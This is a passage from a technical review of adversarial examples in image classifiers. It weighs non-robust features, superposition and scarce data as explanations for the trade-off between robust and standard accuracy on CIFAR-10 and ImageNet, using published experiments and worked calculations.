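2. For each training picture, choose a target class and find a perturbation, with an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, that makes the network answer with that class.
3. Label the perturbed picture with the target class. To a person, the picture looks unchanged and the label looks wrong.
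4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The target class was random in one version and the next class on a fixed list in the other. In the second version, every bird picture was therefore labeled "cat" and every cat picture "deer". The researchers also used Restricted ImageNet, here with nine groups of classes and a perturbation budget of 3.

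| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% on either dataset. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that learned from the visible content of those training pictures would call an unaltered cat a deer. The new network gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the next class only 16.2%. It must have learned to recognize cats from bird pictures with an invisible perturbation towards "cat".

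If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, training on them would not have helped the second network recognise real cats. They must therefore contain patterns that also occur in unaltered cat pictures. Perturbations computed on a robust network did not help in this way. A network trained on them gave the correct class 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5%.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were the ones that the first network's adversarial examples fooled most often. This result also fits the earlier explanation of transfer, that different networks rely on the same non-robust features, although five designs are a small sample.

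### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these findings. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each rebuilt the mislabelled-data experiment and got the same effect.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, then showed that other adversarial examples behave differently. He looked for perturbations that fooled one network into choosing the target class while ten others, trained from different random starts, still gave the right answer. At each step the search lowered

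L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct class)

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. Nearly all of these perturbations fooled f, but very few fooled a newly trained network. He then trained networks on the perturbed pictures, with the next class as the label.

| Perturbations | Transfer to a new network | Trained network gives the correct class | Trained network gives the next class |
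|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned only the visible content. An attacker can therefore fool a network without changing any useful feature, and removing non-robust features would not stop every attack. Under the ℓ∞ constraint, even networks trained on the PGD images learned the visible content more often than the hidden patterns, so whether networks prefer non-robust features, as they did in the original experiment, depends on the kind of perturbation.

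He also built a task with no fragile direction in the data. Pictures are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from −1 to +1, and a simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9. When a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 noisy examples, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost every test picture. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting wrong labels, as in Peng and Yang's regression theory.

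Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition is trivial, because every distribution has non-robust features under it. For any robust feature, one can define another function that equals it on every input the distribution can produce and takes the opposite value just beside those inputs. This function is equally useful but not robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition does not fully match the intuitive idea. The objection does not undermine the mislabelled-data result, because a new network can learn from a pattern only if the training pictures contain it.

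### Leakage, distillation and the reply

Goh examined whether robust features could help explain the result with random targets. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the adversary can move it by 0.1. Random labels are initially unrelated to the feature, but the attack moves the feature slightly towards whatever label was drawn. A network could learn the feature's true meaning from this weak correlation. *Robust Feature Leakage* shows that such leakage is possible, and Goh found that it accounts for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. It cannot explain the result with a fixed target, because a dog relabelled "cat" then has a value of −0.9, which still strongly indicates a dog.

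Another comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), described features that are fragile only because they mix a useful, robust part with a useless, fragile one. An attack on such a feature would change only the useless part. A network trained on the relabelled pictures would then link the useful part to the wrong class and fail on real pictures, so the 43.7% accuracy cannot come from features of this kind.

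Eric Wallace, a third commenter, showed that networks also learn from other wrong labels, such as another model's mistakes on its training data or its predictions on unrelated pictures. This suggests that the new network might be copying the old one, whatever the perturbations contain. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answer that the experiment works across different network designs, so the new network must be copying features instead of weights, and that copying helps on real pictures only if those features are useful. Nakkiran's perturbations support this answer, because they reflect the first network's outputs just as faithfully but teach a new network almost nothing about the correct classes.

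In reply to Nakkiran's main objection, Engstrom and colleagues say they meant that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so fixing defects such as overfitting would not eliminate the problem. They add that their account of transfer predicts perturbations that neither transfer to other models nor help train new ones. The reply is convincing, but it leaves only the modest claim that standard attacks reverse patterns that help with classification. Nobody has shown how much accuracy depends on those patterns.

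### Usefulness in other learning tasks

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features help with tasks other than labelling. They made datasets of robust and non-robust features by matching a network's responses, as in the first experiment. They trained networks on each dataset in four ways: with labels, by matching altered copies of the same picture, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. They used a linear classifier on top of each network to measure how much the network had learned about the classes.

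Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy of the same method on original pictures and took the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

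The poor transfer shows that the features are only partly general, but it hardly affects the trade-off. A classifier trained with labels can gain accuracy from a shortcut that is useless for filling in patches, and lose accuracy when robust training removes it. The poor transfer also suggests that a network can reach good accuracy without those particular shortcuts. However, the networks trained without labels were not very robust themselves, so they probably relied on other fragile patterns.

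### Superposition

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes the fragility to superposition, in which a network layer stores more features than it has units. The paper treats each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent many more features if the directions overlap slightly and few features are active at once.

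Suppose one feature's direction overlaps by 0.1 with those of 50 others. If an ordinary picture activates one of those 50 at full strength, it adds 0.1 to the first feature, which the network can cancel with a small negative offset. An adversary can activate all 50 at a strength of 0.1, so that each adds only 0.01 but together they add 0.5. The same arithmetic applies to Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier, with pixels in place of features.

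Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The rarer the features are, the more of them a network represents per dimension, which is called superposition. Across thirty networks with different levels of feature rarity, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where pairs of features shared a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

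Nobody can set the amount of superposition in a real image network, so the evidence from these networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's outputs into separate features, on ordinary and robust versions of ResNet18. The autoencoders reconstructed the robust networks' outputs more accurately, which suggests that features overlap less in those networks. In the last stage of an ordinary network, an unaltered picture activated about 126 features on average, while a picture attacked with PGD activated about 351.

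*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) reports a less regular pattern. It also uses sparse autoencoders, but estimates the number of features from how evenly the network's activity is spread over them. With adversarial training, this count rose to as much as double on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones, though the late rise disappeared in a network a quarter as wide. If adversarial training worked by reducing superposition, the count should have fallen in every case. The count depends on how well the autoencoder works, however, so neither study measures superposition directly.

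*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes from experiments on toy models and vision transformers that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but may not be necessary for it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, is more cautious, noting that the evidence from deep networks only correlates attacks with overlaps near the output and does not trace them through features recovered from intermediate layers.

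Gorton and Lewis also argue that the mislabelled-data result occurs because the perturbations activate mixtures of features that are useful in themselves, so a new network can learn from the perturbations. According to Ilyas and colleagues, the fragile pattern is in the images, and no network of any size could use it safely. If superposition is the cause, the pattern itself may be robust, and the fragility may come from how the network stores it.

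The two accounts therefore differ about what a network loses by becoming robust. Gorton and Lewis predict a "fundamental and unavoidable trade-off", because superposition lets a network act like a much larger one and a robust network would have to give this up. But this follows only if the network's size is fixed. A wide enough network could give each feature its own direction and lose nothing, as we would also expect if the models are too simple. Bereska and colleagues' finding that wider networks gain features under adversarial training is consistent with this.

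### Whether robust models see as people do

If robust training stops a model from using patterns that people cannot see, the model should rely more on what people do see. Tsipras and colleagues found signs of this in the slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel. When plotted as an image, these slopes look like noise for an ordinary network, but for a robust one they follow edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers also used PGD to make changes far larger than the training budget allowed. The resulting images looked like noisy copies of the originals for ordinary networks, but often looked like a different class for robust networks.

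Ilyas and colleagues proved a related result for two Gaussian classes, where robust training can bring the slopes closer to the line joining the class centres. In the earlier example with one broad and one narrow axis, the ordinary classifier's slopes are 67 degrees from that line and the robust classifier's are 11 degrees from it. Following a robust classifier's slopes therefore moves an input more directly towards the other class, which may be why the altered pictures look meaningful.

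This evidence consists of selected pictures that readers judge for themselves. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's experiments provide stronger evidence, because perturbations from robust networks changed the categories that people reported. People can also perceive some of what fools a network. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a test in which people guessed the labels that a computer would give to adversarial images and did well above chance on most of them.

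Reznik and colleagues tested the claim on pictures far from any training photograph. A search program adjusted the input of an image generator until two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, for example over whether a picture showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each of 1,008 pictures. The four classifiers in the study agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to target them, while a person's answer matched the majority of the other viewers at least 85% of the time.

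The figures near 50% are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they seem. The two classifiers disagree on each picture and people can choose only between their two answers, so every human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four classifiers had to be 50%. One classifier could still have agreed with people far more often than the rest, but none did. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these models did not agree with people any more often.

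Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary networks, so their results do not show that robust training fails to bring models closer to people. They cite an earlier study on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the robust model when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Both findings can be true, because robust training constrains a model only within a small distance of its training images.

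### How much of the lost accuracy non-robust features explain

A network's accuracy with non-robust features alone does not show how much accuracy it would lose without them, because robust features may carry the same information. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which one feature separates two classes by a wide gap and another by a narrow one. Ordinary training uses both features and produces a fragile classifier, while robust training ignores the narrow-gap feature and produces a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy. Giving up a non-robust feature lowers standard accuracy only if the feature helps classify examples that the robust features cannot, as the weak features do in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues.

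On CIFAR-10, robust and non-robust features seem to overlap heavily in the information they provide about the class. Non-robust features alone gave between 44% and 88% standard accuracy, depending on how the dataset was built. Yet adversarial training lowered the same network's accuracy only from 95.3% to 90.8%, and the loss of non-robust features can account for at most that drop. Prach and Lampert's low-variance directions show a similar overlap, since an ordinary network lost about three points of accuracy without them.

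A network with no non-robust features might lose more than 4.4 points of accuracy. The adversarially trained network probably kept some of these features, because it still got 20% of test pictures right only when they were unaltered. But more training data may recover part of the 4.4-point loss. Ilyas and colleagues note that a network that discards non-robust features learns less from each picture and should need more pictures.

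Non-robust features are therefore a good explanation for why attacks on ordinary networks work and transfer, and a plausible explanation for a loss of a few points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. These experiments did not cover CIFAR-100 or the full ImageNet, where the average losses are larger.

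## Whether data, scale and training methods close the gap

The explanations also differ on whether more training data, larger networks or better training methods would restore the lost standard accuracy. Researchers have tried all three on CIFAR-10, and the gap in standard accuracy has shrunk considerably but not disappeared.

### Two measurements that seem to disagree

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on different amounts of data from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, clearly on MNIST and less clearly on the other two. The benefit shrank as they added data, and on the full datasets the robust networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10 when they trained on between 1,250 and all 50,000 images, with the largest loss of standard accuracy on the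 small subsets.

The two groups got similar results with the full CIFAR-10 training set. Both trained networks on equal parts unaltered and attacked images with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, and standard accuracy fell by about 2 points in each experiment (from 92.20% to 90.13% and from 94.63% to 92.69%). Their disagreement is therefore about small training sets, and much of it comes from results on MNIST. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so ignoring moderate changes in brightness discards little information, and learning to do so can make up for having few training examples. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore brightness changes matters less for photographs.

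The perturbation budgets also differ. For CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues mostly used 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.314 in the ℓ2 norm, while Raghunathan and colleagues used 1/255 and 2/255. The drop in standard accuracy depends heavily on the budget. When Tsipras and colleagues trained only on attacked images, standard accuracy fell by 2.6 points at 2/255, 5.7 at 4/255 and 12.6 at 8/255.

Raghunathan and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy could vanish with unlimited data. Their measurements support the view that the loss comes from too little data, but only for perturbation budgets up to a quarter of the usual size. They chose small budgets because their network was too small to fit the training images under stronger attacks, so model size was also a limit.

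### How more data can widen the gap

As training data increases, the gap between ordinary and robust models can also grow before it shrinks. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved this for some simple distributions. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) examined how the robust model's own performance on unaltered data changes with the size of the training set.

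A version of their setting with one feature is easy to calculate. The feature x equals the label y (+1 or −1) plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The learner chooses a weight w between −1 and +1, and its loss is −y·w·x, so a weight of 1 is best for unaltered data. Let u be the average of y·x over the training examples. Ordinary training sets w to +1 if u is positive and to −1 if it is negative. Adversarial training does the same if u is further than ε from zero, and otherwise sets w to 0, because an adversary could cancel the feature's apparent benefit. The average weights are:

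| Training examples | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, ε = 0.5 | Adversarial training, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With ε = 0.5, the gap grows from about 0.01 to 0.11 and then closes. Two experiments covering different parts of such a curve would show opposite trends, which may be another reason Tsipras and Raghunathan disagree.

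With ε = 1.2, the perturbation budget exceeds the feature's average link to the label, and more data eventually makes the robust model less accurate on unaltered inputs. When examples are few, chance sometimes makes the feature look strong enough to use. With many examples, the feature proves too weak and the model drops it. The final loss of accuracy comes from the data distribution itself, and the small training set had partly hidden it.

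Min and colleagues also describe budgets just below the feature's average strength, at which more data first helps, then hurts, then helps again. This part of their theorem looks doubtful, because in the one-feature calculation every additional example raises the average weight whenever ε is below 1.

The paper's other example uses error rates instead of the linear loss. Pairs of points lie 0.1 above and 0.1 below a horizontal line, the upper ones positive and the lower ones negative. Before seeing any data, the learner places its boundary on the line, which classifies every point correctly. With ε = 0.3, a positive training point pushes the boundary down to −0.2 at that position, and the negative point there is now on the wrong side. Each new position in the training set adds an error this way. But the perturbation budget exceeds the distance of 0.2 between the classes, so the perturbations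 change the true label. Both examples are far simpler than image classification, and the paper's experiments also use simple models.

### TRADES and the weight on robustness

Standard and robust accuracy can also change when the data and the network stay the same. TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues designed, has a setting for this purpose. Its loss is

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of D(f(x), f(x′))

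The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. In the second, D measures how much the model's output changes under the worst perturbation, usually as the KL divergence between the output probabilities with and without it. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues wrote as 1/λ, sets how heavily the loss penalizes this change. Ordinary adversarial training instead compares the output at x′ with the correct label.

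Suppose two models are trained for a task with two labels. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 at x but only 0.6 at the worst x′, so its ordinary loss is 0.105 and its D is 0.226. The second gives the correct label 0.6 at both points, so its ordinary loss is 0.511 and its D is zero. With β = 1, the first model has the lower total, 0.33 against 0.51. With β = 6, its total rises to 1.46 while the second model's stays at 0.51, so training would favour the second.

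At each training step, the method searches for x′ with PGD. The search has to begin slightly away from x, because D is zero and has no slope at x itself. Zhang and colleagues then measured the effect of β on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about 8/255:

| β | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
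| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first step, from 0.1 to 0.2, raises robust accuracy by 11.2 points and lowers standard accuracy by 1.8. The last step raises robust accuracy by only 1.0 point and lowers standard accuracy by 2.1. The robust accuracies are probably a little too high, since PGD is a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

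This curve is good evidence of a trade-off for one network and one training method, but the dataset alone does not determine where the curve lies. A larger network, WideResNet-34-10, reached 88.64% standard accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under the same attack with β = 1, which is better on both measures than the ResNet-18 with β = 2. This suggests that small models are part of the problem. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by only 0.25 percentage points.

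### Robust self-training

The second term of the TRADES loss does not use labels, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. Robust self-training takes advantage of such images in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new model on both sets. The loss rewards it for matching the labels on unaltered inputs and for keeping its answers under attack.

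Raghunathan and colleagues' earlier regression example shows why this can work. Robust training split a total of 1 equally between the first two parameters, which raised the standard error from 1 to 2.75. Robust self-training keeps the same total but divides it so that the predictions stay as close as possible to the ordinary model's on typical inputs. A change in the second parameter counts ten times as much as an equal change in the first, so the method gives (10/11, 1/11, 1), which is close to the true (1, 0, 1) and lowers the standard error to 0.09.

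Raghunathan and colleagues studied linear regression without noise, where the allowed perturbations do not change the true value and the supply of unlabelled inputs is unlimited. They proved that the standard error after robust self-training is never higher than the ordinary model's, and that the robust error equals the standard error. The unlabelled inputs remove the trade-off because the learner can use them to find which directions matter most for typical predictions, instead of depending on an inductive bias that treats all directions alike.

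Raghunathan and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and up to 500,000 extra unlabelled images. They measured robust accuracy with PGD.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
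| Robustness term only on unlabelled images | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The fair comparison is between models that used the same images. Without the extra images, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 7.9 points. With them, it lowered accuracy by 4.6 points relative to ordinary self-training, so extra data and a suitable method removed about two-fifths of the loss. How the network uses the images also matters. The model in the fifth row was trained on the same 500,000 images but without the ordinary model's labels for them, and it had the lowest standard accuracy in the table.

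At a perturbation budget of 2/255, a smaller network reached 95.15% accuracy after robust self-training, about half a point above an ordinary network's 94.63%. But the ordinary network was trained without extra images. Ordinary self-training raised the larger network's accuracy by 1.2 points, and a similar gain here would put the ordinary network ahead again.

Some robust training does not reduce standard accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, its standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it further to 95.8%. Robustness to changes that occur naturally in photographs can evidently help a classifier, so the trade-off depends on the kind of perturbation as well as its size.

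### Scaling up adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues tested how much robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 could improve with more data and larger networks. In 238 training runs, they used WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters and 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images varied in quality, which they measured with FID. This score measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, and zero means a perfect match.

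They then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. With N parameters, D training images and perfect image quality, one of these laws is

loss = 0.48 + 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23

The loss here is the TRADES loss on attacked test images with β = 5, so it combines ordinary and adversarial performance. Halving the second term requires about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the third requires about 20 times as many images. Training computation grows with the product of parameters and images, so halving both terms takes roughly 370 times as much.

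The first term of the loss does not shrink as the network and dataset grow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated robust accuracy as 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, which gives a ceiling of about 90% for an unlimited network and unlimited perfect data. With images from their best generator, which had an FID of 1.65, the first term rises to 0.56 and the ceiling falls to about 84%.

"Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" puts human performance at about 90% and estimates that reaching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The paper's best model, a WideResNet-94-16, took more than 10²¹ operations. It trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different generated images, mixed with one real image for every seven generated ones. It ranks first on RobustBench, with 93.68% standard and 73.71%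 robust accuracy.

The scaling laws also showed that the previous leading model was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained on more images, was about one point more robust, reaching 71.59% robust and 93.11% standard accuracy. In this range, extra data improved robustness more than extra parameters did, which favours scarce data over overly simple models as the explanation for the gap.

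The predicted ceiling is much less certain than these comparisons. It is extrapolated from models with at most about 74% robust accuracy, and another formula fitted to the same kind of data implies a ceiling of about 87%. A new architecture or training method could also follow a different law. The laws do not predict standard accuracy separately, so they cannot show whether the loss of standard accuracy would disappear.

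### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

To find out where the ceiling might come from, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack made their best model misclassify. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled the unaltered versions. On average, they were 25 percentage points less accurate on the attacked images, and each person was at least 21 points less accurate.

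An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave it its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class, so the attack had apparently turned the image into a picture of a different object. In the rest, the original object had become unrecognisable or unclear.

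| Test images counted | Best model | Best model's correct answers plus the average person's |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| Without the 727 invalid images | 79.49% | 96.46% |

The last column assumes that people would correctly label every attacked image that the model got right. It is also an optimistic estimate of human robustness, since the attacks were aimed at the network. The close match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling of 90% could be a coincidence, since there were only three participants, all from the research team.

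The study still supports the view that robustness is wrongly defined, because it found label-changing perturbations within the budget that the main CIFAR-10 benchmark uses. Invalid images could also explain some of the loss of standard accuracy. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the weaker attack used during training made a horse look partly like a dog. A network that learns to label such images "horse" may then mislabel real dogs. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

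The 727 images also give a rough idea of how much accuracy a robust classifier might have to lose because of the data. Chowdhury and Urner's bound limits that loss to the share of pictures within the perturbation budget of the Bayes classifier's boundary. About 2.8% of the test images turned into a different object, and 7.3% were invalid in either way. If the true share is in this range, the data could explain much of the 3.7-point gap between the most accurate robust CIFAR-10 model and the best ordinary one, but not the average loss of 12 points. The true share may be higher, since a different attack could change other pictures.

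### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

Another way to recover standard accuracy is to combine two finished models. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, averaged the probabilities of an ordinary classifier g and a robust classifier h:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · g(x) + α · h(x)

The mixture gives the robust classifier a weight α of at least one half. Before mixing, the ordinary classifier's probability is set to 1 for its chosen label and 0 for all others. The robust classifier can then overrule it only if the robust classifier's probability for its own chosen label exceeds its probability for the ordinary classifier's label by more than (1 − α)/α.

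With α = 0.6, the required lead is two-thirds. Suppose the ordinary classifier answers "dog" with full confidence. If the robust one gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.3, the mixed scores are 0.30 for "cat" and 0.58 for "dog", so the answer is "dog". If the robust one gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.05, the mixed scores are 0.54 and 0.43, so the answer is "cat". With α below one half, the required lead would be more than 1, which is impossible, so an attack that fooled the ordinary classifier would always succeed.

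Mixing a robust classifier with an ordinary one helps because robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. The ordinary classifier can therefore correct the robust one's low-confidence mistakes on unaltered pictures. When a picture has been attacked, the ordinary classifier is usually wrong, but the robust one is often confident enough to outweigh it. Bai and colleagues increased this difference in confidence with a nonlinear function that has only three adjustable parameters, so neither network needs further training.

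On CIFAR-100, the mixture had a standard accuracy of about 83%, 7.86 points higher than the leading single robust model, and a robust accuracy of about 42%, 0.87 points lower than that model. Bai and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack and with stronger attacks adapted to the mixture.

A mixture is itself a classifier, so this result limits how much of the trade-off can be due to the data. On these test images, at least 7.86 points of the single robust model's loss of accuracy were avoidable with a small reduction in robustness. The result distinguishes less clearly between the other explanations, because the mixture has the combined size of two networks and its ordinary network may have learned from additional data. The mixture's standard accuracy is still about 13 points below that of the best ordinary CIFAR-100 model.

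### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Better training methods could in principle recover standard accuracy without more data or a larger network. In April 2026, Wang, Ye and colleagues proposed one in *Robust Alignment*, based on an experiment with training images close to the decision boundary. They picked out correctly classified images that the network misclassified under an attack one-tenth the usual maximum size. Weakening the perturbations of these images during training hardly affected robustness, and with perturbations of a suitable strength, standard accuracy improved. Weakening the perturbations of the other images made the network much less robust.

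Their method therefore uses a smaller, fixed budget for images near the boundary. It also adds a term to the loss:

1. Make two randomly altered copies of a training picture, for example by cropping it differently.
2. Attack each copy, then blend the two attacked copies into one picture.
3. Penalise the network if its output for the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies.

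This encourages the network's output to change gradually as the input changes, whereas ordinary adversarial training demands the same label throughout the budget.

The comparison below uses a small network, PreActResNet-18, with the usual ℓ∞ budget and AutoAttack. Weight averaging, the simplest strong baseline, uses a running average of the network's weights over training steps. Wang and colleagues built this version of their method on the code of ReBAT, a method from 2023. RPAT is a method from 2025.

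| Method | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% | 57.26% | 25.83% |
| ReBAT | 82.09% | 50.72% | 56.13% | 27.60% |
| RPAT | 82.27% | 50.75% | 56.43% | 27.63% |
| Robust Alignment | 82.76% | 51.65% | 56.92% | 28.08% |

Robust Alignment beats ReBAT and RPAT on both standard and robust accuracy, by less than a point each time. RPAT and ReBAT score almost the same. Compared with weight averaging, the simplest baseline, Robust Alignment gains about two points of robust accuracy but loses a little standard accuracy, so it is not clearly better. Some of the figures come from the methods' original papers, so differences of a few tenths of a point are unreliable.

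On a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, a basic version of Robust Alignment raised standard accuracy from 87.49% to 87.54% and robust accuracy from 50.96% to 51.76%, relative to plain adversarial training. Robust self-training with 500,000 extra images raised standard accuracy by 4.5 points on the same kind of network. If the inductive bias of adversarial training is a large part of the problem, these newer methods have not yet provided a much better bias for training on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images.

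### What generated images add

The large gains from generated images are weaker evidence than they appear that training data are too scarce. The generators were themselves trained on CIFAR-10 images, so most of what they can add was already in the original training set. A generator also has its own inductive bias about how photographs vary, which the classifier picks up from the generated images. The gains may therefore come as much from a better inductive bias as from new information.

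Bartoldson and colleagues' model also has no counterpart trained without adversarial examples. Its standard accuracy is 6.4 points higher than that of Raghunathan and colleagues' adversarially trained network, but it is also larger, and a network trained normally on the same images might have improved too. To measure how the loss of accuracy changes with the amount of data, researchers would need to train the same large network with and without adversarial examples on growing sets of new photographs, keeping the perturbation budget at 8/255.
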